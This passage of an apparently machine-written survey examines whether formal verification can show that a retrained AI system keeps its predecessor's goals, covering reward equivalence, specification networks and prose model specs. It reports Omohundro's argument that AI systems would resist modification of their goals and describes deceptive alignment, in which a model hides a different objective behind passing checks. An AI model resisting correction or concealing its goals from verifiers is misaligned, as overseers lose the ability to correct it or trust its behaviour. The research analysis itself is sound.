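# Formal specifications as a target for verifying that an AI system keeps its goals

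## Goals, specifications and learned systems

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do, precise enough that a given behaviour either satisfies it or does not. Engineers have written such specifications for decades, mostly for circuits and software, and have used programs to prove that a design satisfies them. Developers retrain, edit and replace AI systems, and someone who relied on an old version may want proof that the new one still pursues the same goals. One proposal in AI safety is to write those goals as a formal specification and check each version against it.

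Goal preservation means that a system still pursues the same goals after it is modified or replaced. The system before the change is the predecessor, and the system after it is the successor. Nobody has yet proved goal preservation for anything like a modern language model, partly because "pursues" and "same goals" must be defined before a proof can begin.

### What a formal check consists of

A formal check starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to verify. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) label these S, E and Φ in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. A property is one checkable statement within a specification, usually of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the system satisfies the property or to find a counterexample, a concrete input on which the system violates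 it.

For example, a cash machine's program might read a balance b and a requested amount r. If r ≤ b, it pays out r and then charges a fee of 2. The bank cares about one property: for all whole numbers b and r from 0 to 1,000, the balance afterwards is not negative. The pair b = 100 and r = 100 is a counterexample, because the account ends at −2. Only about one pair in 500 violates the property, so a tester who tried a hundred random pairs would miss the fault roughly four times in five.

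Suppose the programmer now changes the condition to r + 2 ≤ b. The property is now true, but whether a verifier can prove it depends on the verifier's method. A crude verifier might keep only a range for each quantity. From the fact that b and r both lie between 0 and 1,000, it would calculate that b − r − 2 lies between −1,002 and 998, and it would return "unknown" because that range includes negative numbers. A better verifier also keeps the fact that the machine pays only when r + 2 ≤ b, from which b − r − 2 ≥ 0 follows in one step.

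A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. The crude verifier is sound, since "unknown" is not a claim of proof. The tester would be an unsound verifier if he announced a proof after a hundred clean trials. A verifier is complete if it eventually proves or disproves every property it is given. The crude verifier is incomplete, because it would answer "unknown" about the repaired cash machine no matter how long it ran.

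Papers on neural networks do not use "sound" and "complete" uniformly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires a sound solver to be right when it answers "holds", but the solver may still answer "violated" about a property that is true. Completeness rules out such false alarms, and finishing in finite time is a separate requirement. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition of soundness, under which a verifier produces only valid proofs and only genuine counterexamples. A sound verifier's proofs are therefore equally trustworthy under both definitions, but its reported violations are less reliable under the first.

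A proof holds only relative to S, E and Φ as written. If two machines can draw on one account at the same moment and E leaves this out, the proof about the repaired program remains valid, but the account can still be overdrawn. The proof can also be valid when Φ is not the property people want. Safety engineers divide their work into four tasks: specifying the properties they want, validating that those properties are desirable, designing and building a system that has them, and verifying that it does. A verifier helps only with the last task. Whether the bank's customers would have preferred a small overdraft to a refusal at midnight is a question for validation, which a proof about the program can't answer.

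### Why a trained network is different

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from weights set by training and not from rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, which passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative results by zero. The network is therefore a mathematical function f, and a property of it has the usual form "for every x in a set X, f(x) lies in a set Y". The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example, in which f(x) = x, x ranges over the numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The property is false, and x = 0.99 is a counterexample.

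A trained network is hard to check because of its scale and lack of structure, even though anyone with the file of weights can inspect all of it, according to Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. The networks they discussed could contain hundreds of millions of weights, and current ones are far larger. The researchers, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and they give two examples that average scores had not revealed. In the first, an image classifier identified a photograph as a three-toed sloth with over 99% confidence, then labelled it a race car with the same confidence after each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078, too little for a human viewer to notice. In the second, agents that matched human performance on average at a navigation task failed completely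 on some surprisingly simple mazes.

For goals, the lack of structure matters more than scale, which is at least a familiar kind of problem. A programmer gave the cash machine's program a variable to hold the balance, and the word "balance" in the specification refers to that variable. By contrast, a small network might have two inputs, x and y, and two internal units, one computing max(0, x − y) and the other max(0, y − x). Its output is their sum, which equals the distance between x and y. A verifier can prove at once that the output is never negative. But the weights (all 1 or −1) are the same whether the network measures the gap between two vehicles or the disagreement between two thermometers, because what the numbers are for depends on how the network connects to the world.

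A person can work out what a network with six weights computes. In a large network, training sets all the weights together, to whatever combination lowers the training error, and no part is labeled "goal" or "pedestrian". A specification that uses those words can't be checked against the network until someone finds or builds a connection between the two. So the successes of formal methods elsewhere, including proofs about ordinary compiled code, do not carry over directly.

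### Why anyone asks for goal preservation

Omohundro (2007) gave an early reason to take goal preservation seriously, arguing in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would have reason to protect their goals from modification and would come to do so. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008.

The argument begins with a system that chooses actions by how well they serve some goal. Once capable enough, the system can change its own software, and such a change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would keep helping it, while an accidental change to its goal would keep doing harm as measured by the goal it has now. The system uses its current goal to evaluate its choices, so a future in which it pursues something else scores badly. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of an agent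 that loves books and acquires, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, the goal of burning them. To avoid such accidents, the system would have reason to write its goal out explicitly as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and to guard that function closely.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. First, a utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero, in which case the agent does best to overwrite it. Second, storing the function might take so many resources that the agent does better to delete the parts unlikely to matter. The third exception, which he thought more interesting, arises in conflicts, where an agent may gain by making itself want revenge even when revenge harms it, and showing this to its opponents to deter them.

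The argument applies to systems that have a goal and can predict how a change to themselves would affect it. Omohundro claimed that sufficiently powerful systems would converge on this pattern. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent others cannot exploit must behave as if it maximised some utility function. An agent can behave this way without storing the function anywhere an inspector could read it. Omohundro accepted that the goals of early systems might be only implicit in an algorithm, which is a fair description of a trained network. The argument also applies to bad goals, since a system with a bad goal has just as much reason to keep it.

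The practical case for goal preservation does not depend on any of this. Developers already retrain their models on new data, edit them to remove faults and retire them in favour of successors. Increasingly they use AI systems to write the code and to help run the training. Every such step produces different weights, and a proof about the old weights is not a proof about the new ones. Seshia and colleagues saw two ways to deal with systems that go on learning: verification must account for future changes in advance, or it must run again as the system changes. (Some theoretical designs would have a program rewrite itself only after it had proved that the rewrite was an improvement.)

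### The wish, the training objective and the behaviour

Suppose people want a chatbot that gives accurate answers, and they train it on ratings from users. Users tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbot learns to flatter. "The specification" of this chatbot could mean any of three things, which researchers at DeepMind named in 2018. The ideal specification is what people want, here accuracy. The design specification is what they train the system on, here the ratings. The revealed specification describes what the system actually does, here flattery. ZDNet reported that the researchers also called these the wish, the design and the behaviour, and that they described a specification problem as a mismatch between the wish and the behaviour.

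*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines the design specification broadly. For an agent that learns from rewards, it includes the reward function (which gives a number to each step the agent takes), the training environment and the training algorithm. A developer who trains a successor in a different environment therefore changes the design specification, even if the reward function stays the same. This makes using the same reward function a weak reason to expect the successor to have the same goals.

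A formal check adds another written object, the property Φ, which need not match any of the other three. The verifier compares Φ with a mathematical model of the system's behaviour, but people must judge whether Φ matches the wish. The result also depends on whether the standard is the predecessor's behaviour or the wish itself. If Φ requires only that the successor act as the predecessor did, a flattering chatbot's equally flattering successor correctly passes, because the check tests only preservation. If Φ expresses the wish for accuracy, the predecessor already fails, and there may be no good version to preserve.

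### Satisfying a property and having a goal

Even a well-chosen property describes only behaviour, so proving it may not show which goal a system has. For example, a delivery robot might be trained in buildings where the charging point is always beside the exit. A verifier could prove that the robot ends its shift at the charging point in every building of this kind, but the proof would hold whether the robot seeks the charging point or the exit. The two goals would lead to different behaviour in a building with a different layout, which is outside the set X that the property covers. A failed check doesn't show that the robot has the wrong goal either, since a robot that does seek the charging point may get stuck on a staircase.

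Kenton and colleagues distinguish behaviour alignment, where an agent acts in accordance with what a human wants, from intent alignment, where it is trying to do so. An agent can have the right intent and still make mistakes. The worse case for a verifier is a network that training has turned into an optimiser with its own objective, which differs from the training objective but leads to the same actions during training. Such a system might even act on the training objective as a means to another end, which the alignment literature calls deceptive alignment. Every specified property of its behaviour on familiar inputs could hold despite the different objective. Asking the system what it is trying to do would not settle the matter, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer.

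Verifying a system's goal directly would require stating that goal as a formal property, and in 2021 Kenton and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to express an AI agent's intent mathematically. They also describe a workaround, which is to treat a system as pursuing an objective whenever that assumption predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to the objective. This seems reasonable, and it makes behavioural proofs relevant to goals again, but a claim about goals then applies only to the situations in which the predictions hold. That may be enough for a robot in a known set of buildings. It looks much less adequate for a general-purpose system whose successors will meet situations that nobody listed.

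### What has to hold

For a passed check to show that a successor has kept its predecessor's goals, several conditions must hold together:

- Someone can write the goal down as a formal specification, and what they write captures the goal itself and not something easier to state that usually goes along with it.
- The terms of the specification refer to something in the network or in its inputs and outputs. If the specification mentions pedestrians or honesty, some mathematical object has to stand for them.
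- The check finishes, on networks of the size people actually use, with an answer other than "unknown".
- The result holds for the deployed system. A proof normally concerns a full-precision mathematical model of the network, while the deployed version may round its numbers differently. The constructions in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploit this gap, and they provably mislead every sound verifier known to the researchers who built them.
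- Developers can repeat the check after each change, at a cost they are willing to pay, and small permitted differences do not add up over many versions to a different goal.

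## Writing the goal as something that can be checked

Suppose a delivery company wants its robot to bring parcels quickly, stay clear of people and keep enough charge to get home. Someone has to state this goal mathematically before anyone can verify that a retrained robot still has it. Several kinds of formal object can represent the goal, and each leaves out a different part of it.

### Forms a written goal can take

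A reward function might give the robot 10 points for each delivery and subtract 1 for each minute on the road. A utility function assigns such numbers to whole outcomes. Researchers usually pair a reward function with a model of the environment called a Markov decision process. The model lists the possible states and actions, gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and sets a discount, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total. A check would have to show that in every state the robot's action comes close enough to the best total available. Rewards handle trade-offs well, because the numbers set how many minutes a delivery is worth, but they are worse at expressing prohibitions, because a robot penalized for hitting someone could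 still do it if other rewards outweighed the penalty.

Some goals concern a pattern of behaviour, which a reward for single steps may be unable to express. For example, a vehicle may have to drive on the same side of the road in two towns, where either side is acceptable. If always driving on the left and always driving on the right both earn the maximum reward, then either side is a best choice in each town. Driving on the left in one town and on the right in the other therefore also earns the maximum, and no reward that depends only on the current step can rule out this mixture.

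Temporal logic handles the example of the two towns easily because its formulas describe whole histories. The operator "always" requires a condition to hold at every step from now on, and "eventually" requires it to hold now or at some later step. The rule for the vehicle is "always left, or always right". For the robot, an engineer could write "always (charge above zero)" and "always (if someone has ordered a parcel, eventually it arrives)". A model checker, a verifier for such formulas, explores the states that the robot and its surroundings can reach and looks for a history that breaks the formula. It might find a route to an empty battery, or a loop in which the robot circles forever with the parcel on board. However, a history can only satisfy a formula or break it, with no degrees in between, so a parcel that arrives after nine years satisfies the delivery formula as fully as one that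 arrives the same day.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including temporal logic and reward machines (rewards that also depend on a small memory of what has happened). It proves that each of these two can express a task that the other cannot.

Verifiers for neural networks mostly work with simpler, input-output properties. For example, a property might require the commanded speed to stay below 0.2 metres per second whenever the sensor reports an obstacle within a metre. Checking this requires only the network's function, not a model of the street. But the property does not constrain the output for any other input, and it does not rank the outputs it allows, so a robot that never leaves its dock satisfies it.

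A developer can also avoid writing the goal down and point to a reference system, usually the predecessor. The check is then that the two outputs differ by no more than some tolerance on every input in a set. This covers habits that nobody thought to list, but it also preserves faults, as with the flattering chatbot, and it can't tell an improvement from a loss. (The reference could instead be a separate network that stands for one concept, such as "pedestrian".)

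### Why the reward function is hard to find

Of these objects, a reward function is closest to what people usually mean by a goal, because it ranks everything the agent might do. But training uses the reward function to adjust the weights and doesn't necessarily leave a copy of it in them, so it may not be possible to read the function out of the predecessor and the successor and compare the two.

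Nor can the developer assume that the trained system pursues the reward function used in training. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it almost never holds. They split the gap between the trained model's score and the best possible score into three errors:

- Approximation error arises because the network's architecture may be unable to represent the best function.
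- Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample and not the whole range of situations the model will meet.
- Optimisation error arises because training stops short of the best weights for that sample.

None of these errors can be negative, so the model meets its objective exactly only if all three are zero. This alone is a weak result, since a model could fall slightly short of the optimum and still be pursuing the right goal. Estimation error matters more for goals, because many functions fit the same training sample but give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Maier and colleagues mention an image model that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

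The remaining option is to infer a reward function from the system's behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. This is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, though some of the differences between them are harmless.

### Different payments, same best policy

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a way to change the rewards without changing the optimal policy. The method, called potential shaping, uses any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. For every step from a state s to a state s′, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor.

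Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 1, moving from B to A gives a reward of 2, and staying put gives no reward. The potential is 0 for A and 10 for B.

| Step | Original payment | Added term | New payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| B to A | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −8 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
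| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

Under the original payments, the best policy is to move at every step. Its discounted total is about 14.74 for an agent that starts in A and 15.26 for one that starts in B. Under the new payments, the totals are about 14.74 and 5.26. The change lowers the total for an agent that starts in B by exactly 10 whatever policy it follows, and moving at every step is still best.

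The reason is that the added terms cancel. On arriving in B, the agent receives 0.9 times B's potential. On its next step it loses B's full potential, but the discount reduces that loss to the same amount because it comes one step later. Only the potential of the starting state is left over, and no policy can affect that. Someone who compared the two lists of rewards number by number would wrongly conclude that the goal had changed.

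Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless too. Ng and his co-authors proved that these are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment, and they traced some known faults in reward design to other kinds of bonuses. For example, a designer might reward a robot for each step towards a door but forget to penalize steps away, so the robot can collect rewards by stepping back and forth. Potential shaping would subtract as much for the steps away as the steps forward had earned, after discounting.

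### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Other ambiguities are more serious. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of a reward function remains unknown even with unlimited data. An agent that behaves optimally reveals which actions are best in each state and very little else. In the two-state environment, an agent that always moves is consistent with rewards of 1 and 2, but also with 5 and 5 or 0 and 2.

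An agent's behavior can reveal more about its reward if the agent makes mistakes, provided that the mistakes follow a known pattern. Researchers often assume a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. How often it makes a given mistake then shows how much worse that action is than the best one. But Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward can still change in two ways without changing this agent's policy. One is potential shaping, and the other is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

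Suppose that pressing a button leads to state B or state C with equal probability. One reward function gives a reward of 2 in either case. Another gives 102 for reaching B and −98 for reaching C, which also averages 2. Every policy has the same expected reward under both functions, so behaviour in this environment can't distinguish them. If the button later leads to B 60% of the time, the first function still gives 2 on average, but the second gives 22. The general theorem is that, for any average rewards assigned to the actions whose effects have changed, some reward function gives those averages in the new environment and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. This result relies on letting rewards depend on the state that an action leads to. Complete knowledge of how a predecessor behaved in one environment may therefore reveal almost nothing about its goal in another.

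Asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour can narrow down the reward further. If a judge's errors follow the Boltzmann pattern and the judge compares all possible stretches, unlimited data determine every reward except those for steps that can't occur. This helps a developer learn what people want, but it is less useful for discovering a trained network's goal, because the network's own comparisons are more of the behaviour that is in doubt.

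All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward function into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the agent that always moves may want the payments of 1 and 2 and choose competently. It may instead want the opposite, −1 and −2, and always pick the worst action. It could also want nothing and move by habit.

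A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the last two accounts, though most people would reject them as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Given a program for the agent's behaviour, a few extra instructions turn it into "wants nothing and acts by habit", and two minus signs turn any account into its perverse version. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible account of a human being is longer than the account by habit, because it has to describe in detail how each bias works. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and those cannot come from observation alone.

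Their argument is about humans and an observer who sees only their behaviour. A developer has the advantage of also seeing an AI system's weights and training history. It would be implausible to describe a system trained for high scores as perfectly pursuing low ones. But that judgement is itself an assumption about the planner, and it is much less useful for distinguishing the intended goal from a similar one that scored equally well in training. Audits that search a model for hidden goals must make the same kind of assumption.

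### Measuring whether two goals are the same

"Same goal" therefore has to mean membership of the same equivalence class, a set of reward functions that someone has decided to treat as interchangeable, rather than identical numbers. That decision depends on the situations the successor might meet. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, then picks C, the user's least favourite outcome. A class that contains every reward function with the same best policy in the training environment would therefore be too loose for most purposes.

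Gleave and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number turn one into the other. Members of such a class have the same optimal policies for every starting state and every way the environment might respond to actions, as long as the states, actions and discount stay the same. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), measures how far apart two reward functions are once these harmless differences are gone. It first converts each function to a standard form. When payments depend only on the states before and after a step, the standard payment is

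C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m(s) is the average payment for steps that begin in s, and M is the average over all steps. In the two-state example, with equal weight on every step, both lists of payments become 0.725 for A to B, 0.775 for B to A, −0.725 for staying in A and −0.775 for staying in B. The shaping has vanished.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1. The two lists in the example are at distance 0. A reward function that gives a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for every other step is about 0.86 away from both. The original rewards with their signs reversed are at distance 1 from both.

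When the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small, an agent that optimises one can lose only a limited amount if the other is correct. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance and ‖R‖ is the overall size of the correct rewards. K accounts for steps that the agents take more often than the comparison weighted them. With equal weights, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 10 million for 1,000 states and 10 actions. Unless K is far smaller in practice, the bound is useful only when the distance is very close to zero.

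Later work found other weaknesses. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The loss that EPIC's guarantee permits also grows with the size of the payments, even when harmless shaping causes the increase. In the two-state example, shaping makes the payments about 5.7 times as large overall, so the permitted loss is also about 5.7 times as large, although the most that could be lost is unchanged.

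*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) fixes these guarantees by tying the comparison to one environment. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance removes differences due to shaping and S′-redistribution, scales each function to a standard size and measures what is left. It is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the successor's reward function R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The loss from choosing π₂ over π₁, judged by the predecessor's function R₁, is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst totals under R₁. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same distance and gap. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance can guarantee this lower bound in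 every environment at once, because even opposite goals lead to no loss in a world where actions have no effect.

To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.778, while a comparable STARC distance reached 0.856 and a better-tuned one reached 0.873. A second experiment estimated distances from samples in a simulated reaching task with continuous movement. The true distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward function with an extra target and 1.71 for the exact opposite goal. They ranked the functions correctly, as the researchers wanted, but they could not have been used with a pass mark to certify that two goals were the same.

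Several changes to the environment can break an equivalence:

- A change in how the environment responds to actions leaves EPIC's classes intact. It can break a STARC equivalence, as the button that leads to B 60% of the time does, so the distance has to be calculated for the environment the successor will work in.
- A change in the discount can break both. At a discount of 0.5, the original payments in the two-state example still favour moving at every step. Under the shaped payments, an agent in B gets −2 in total by staying there and −4 by moving at every step, so it stays.
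- An early end has a similar effect. If the run stops after one step from B, the original payments favour moving (2 against 0) and the shaped ones favour staying (−1 against −8). Shaping remains safe in tasks that end only if the potential is zero wherever they end.
- New states or actions fall outside both definitions, because neither reward function assigns them any payment. A more capable successor is likely to have some.

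Both distances also need two written reward functions. Developers often have these because they train chatbots using reward models, which are trained on people's preferences. Comparing the reward models behind two generations would show whether the training target had stayed the same, but not whether the successor had adopted that target as its goal, for the reasons Maier and colleagues give.

### Goals written in prose

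Developers of language models mostly use ordinary prose to describe how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long documents of guidelines and principles that the companies use to shape their models. These are specifications only in a loose sense, because a reader has to judge whether an answer was helpful or avoided harm, and careful readers can disagree.

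Principles can also conflict. Suppose one rule tells a chatbot to answer every question fully and another forbids medical advice. No answer to a question about a drug's dose satisfies both. A verifier given formal versions of the two rules would reject every possible system, including the predecessor, which would expose the conflict immediately. If the rules are written in prose, the conflict can go unnoticed until such a question comes up. Annotators and training algorithms then have to choose between the principles, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes their discretion in doing so as substantial.

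Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases systematically. They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, a much more detailed list than specifications usually contain, and generated scenarios in which a model had to trade some values against others. They then scored how each model's response treated those values and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores across models. They found contradictions between principles, passages open to several readings, and refusals of requests the models should have accepted. High disagreement strongly predicted a problem in the specification.

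Models also differ in their data and training methods, so disagreement doesn't prove that the text is at fault. But the problems appeared even among models trained on the same specification. If two models can learn different priorities from one document, an unchanged document is only weak evidence that a retrained chatbot has kept its priorities.

### Whether harm can be specified at all

Better drafting might remove some of these faults, but Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that it could never remove all of them, because a complete specification of harm is impossible. For a randomly chosen situation, let O be the truth about whether it is harmful and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the truth is, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) is strictly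 less than H(O) when harm is "external", meaning that its definition lies outside the specification.

The first step of the proof already assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. It states that O, because it is external, contains information that the specification lacks. The second step is that a perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts the first. But the first step doesn't hold for a coin toss, whose result is external to the notebook where someone writes it down and has one bit of entropy, because an accurate note records the whole bit. A later summary of the research, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), limits the claim to concepts that are ambiguous or depend on context, and derives it from a standard result called the data processing inequality. That inequality shows only that processing can't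 add information about O, not that some must be missing.

A more modest version of the claim is quite plausible. People mean different things by "harm", and no single rule can match all of those meanings. Großmann (2026) adds in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that values change over time, partly because AI systems influence them. A successor that perfectly satisfies an old specification might then follow values that people no longer hold.

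Even if Young's theorem were sound, it would not apply to partial specifications. The rule "The gripper never applies more than 50 newtons" does not define harm, so a verifier can prove it or find a counterexample however harm is defined. Young accepts that counterexamples can refute individual rules, and the later summary proposes hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which are also partial specifications. Großmann likewise accepts that a developer can state a narrow target explicitly, such as by restricting an agent to approved actions.

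A partial specification preserves only what it lists. Young describes a robot that follows all its rules and still causes psychological harm, a category its designers had not included. If the predecessor avoided that harm for reasons nobody wrote down, its successor could stop avoiding it and still pass every check.

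## Connecting the specification's terms to the learned network

A rule might require a self-driving car to brake for pedestrians, or a chatbot to follow the operator's instruction. A verifier can check such a rule only if someone has defined its terms, such as "pedestrian", using numbers in the network. These could be the network's inputs (pixels, or tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads), its outputs, or its activations, which are the values its units take while it processes an input.

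Some networks are easy to connect to a specification's terms. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, take physical quantities such as distance and speed as inputs, so "the other aircraft is far away" is a condition on one input. A network that takes camera images has no input for "stop sign", so an engineer would have to define the term over pixels by describing every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. As Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who could do that wouldn't need a network to recognise stop signs.

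### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues use another trained network to define the term "stop sign". This specification network, g, receives the same image as the driving network, f, and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the image shows a stop sign. The rule becomes "for every image x, if g(x) is 'yes', then f(x) is 'decelerate'", which involves only the inputs and outputs of the two networks. To check it, the verifier turns every unit of both networks into an equation and uses a solver to search for an image that satisfies the equations but breaks the rule. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds for every possible image.

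The researchers tried this on handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and on German traffic signs. They shrank the traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels and used tiny networks, with at most 105 units between input and output. In 2,200 checks, the verifier proved one rule for all 50 pairs of traffic-sign networks: whenever the detector recognises a given type of sign, the classifier names that type. The verifier ran out of time on one digit benchmark and found counterexamples in all the other checks. These counterexamples are less worrying because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the rules. Xie and colleagues suspect that the 50 proofs succeeded because the images had such low resolution.

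A specification network can also limit a rule to inputs like those in the training data, which is another condition that nobody could write by hand. When the researchers checked whether a digit classifier was always confident in its answers, the verifier searched all possible images and returned counterexamples that often looked like random noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input but does so badly when the input is unfamiliar. When they restricted the rule to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples looked much more like digits.

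The proof now depends on g. If g misses stop signs covered in snow, the rule doesn't apply to them, and f may accelerate past them. A detector that always answers "no" would make the rule true of every driving network. A counterexample shows that the two networks disagree, but not which one is wrong. Shared mistakes are worse, because the verifier finds no counterexample when f and g both overlook the same sign. Xie and colleagues therefore advise developers to train g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply standard detectors. These precautions are sensible, but only testing can show how good g is, because proving that g recognises stop signs would require the definition that g was supposed to replace.

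Relying on a learned detector may be acceptable for stop signs, where people can label thousands of images and mostly agree. A detector for "harm" would have to be trained on labels from people who disagree about what counts as harm, and the proof would treat its outputs as correct.

Software and scale are further obstacles. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the field's mainstream query language cannot express a property of several networks at once. Xie and colleagues had to extend an existing verifier, Marabou, to do so. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods, including the one Xie and colleagues used, cannot handle large networks or inputs with many dimensions.

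Other recent work uses learned components so that specifications can use richer terms. In *NeuroStrata* (2025), a network turns video into a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them, and a temporal-logic formula describes a traffic scene in terms of that graph. Training on the mismatch between the graph and the formula improves the network but doesn't prove anything about it. *RepV* (2025) describes a verifier that judges whether a plan complies with a rule written in ordinary language and estimates the probability that its verdict is correct. Such rules are closer to the way people state goals, but the user gets a probability instead of a proof.

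### Patterns of activation as the definition

A definition can also refer to the network's internals. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposes this in response to a weakness in the usual specification for image classifiers, which requires that small changes to a known image leave its label unchanged. An annual verification contest allowed changes of at most 0.05 per pixel, but any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by clearly more than that in at least one pixel. Proofs about the neighbourhoods of all the training images would therefore cover none of the test images.

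The units in these networks output either zero or a positive number, so each unit is inactive or active for a given image. An activation pattern lists some units that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. To find a pattern for the digit 1, the researchers run all the training images of 1 through the network and set a threshold, for instance 99%. A unit joins the active list if at least 99% of the images activate it, and the inactive list if at most 1% do. A lower threshold puts more units on the lists, which makes the pattern harder to follow. MNIST has 1,135 test images of the digit 1, and the choice of threshold changes the result considerably:

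| Threshold | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

At 99%, the pattern for 1 covers 84% of its test images, and the patterns for the other digits cover between 71% and 82% of theirs. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. At 100%, however, they could construct an input that followed both patterns for any two digits.

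Patterns also helped, though less, with a network that classifies small colour photographs. The researchers took seven photographs that the network was known to misclassify after small changes, and considered only the changed versions that followed the pattern for the correct class. With changes ten times larger than before and a 90% threshold, they could rule out one particular wrong label for three of the seven photographs.

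Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern is, to some extent, a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. More exactly, it defines what this network classifies as a 1. If the network has learned to classify a certain carelessly written 7 as a 1, that 7 may follow the pattern, and the proof will still be valid. The user has to trust that the labels are correct and that the units respond to the concept rather than to something that appears with it. If every pedestrian in the training photographs stands on a pavement, a pattern for "pedestrian" may be a pattern for pavements.

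### Rules from older systems and from data

Some networks replace an older program that people already trust. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SpecTRA, a method that uses the older program to generate the specification. One example is video streaming, where a player must choose the quality of each piece of video before downloading it. A network called Pensieve chooses among six rates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, and two older algorithms do the same job.

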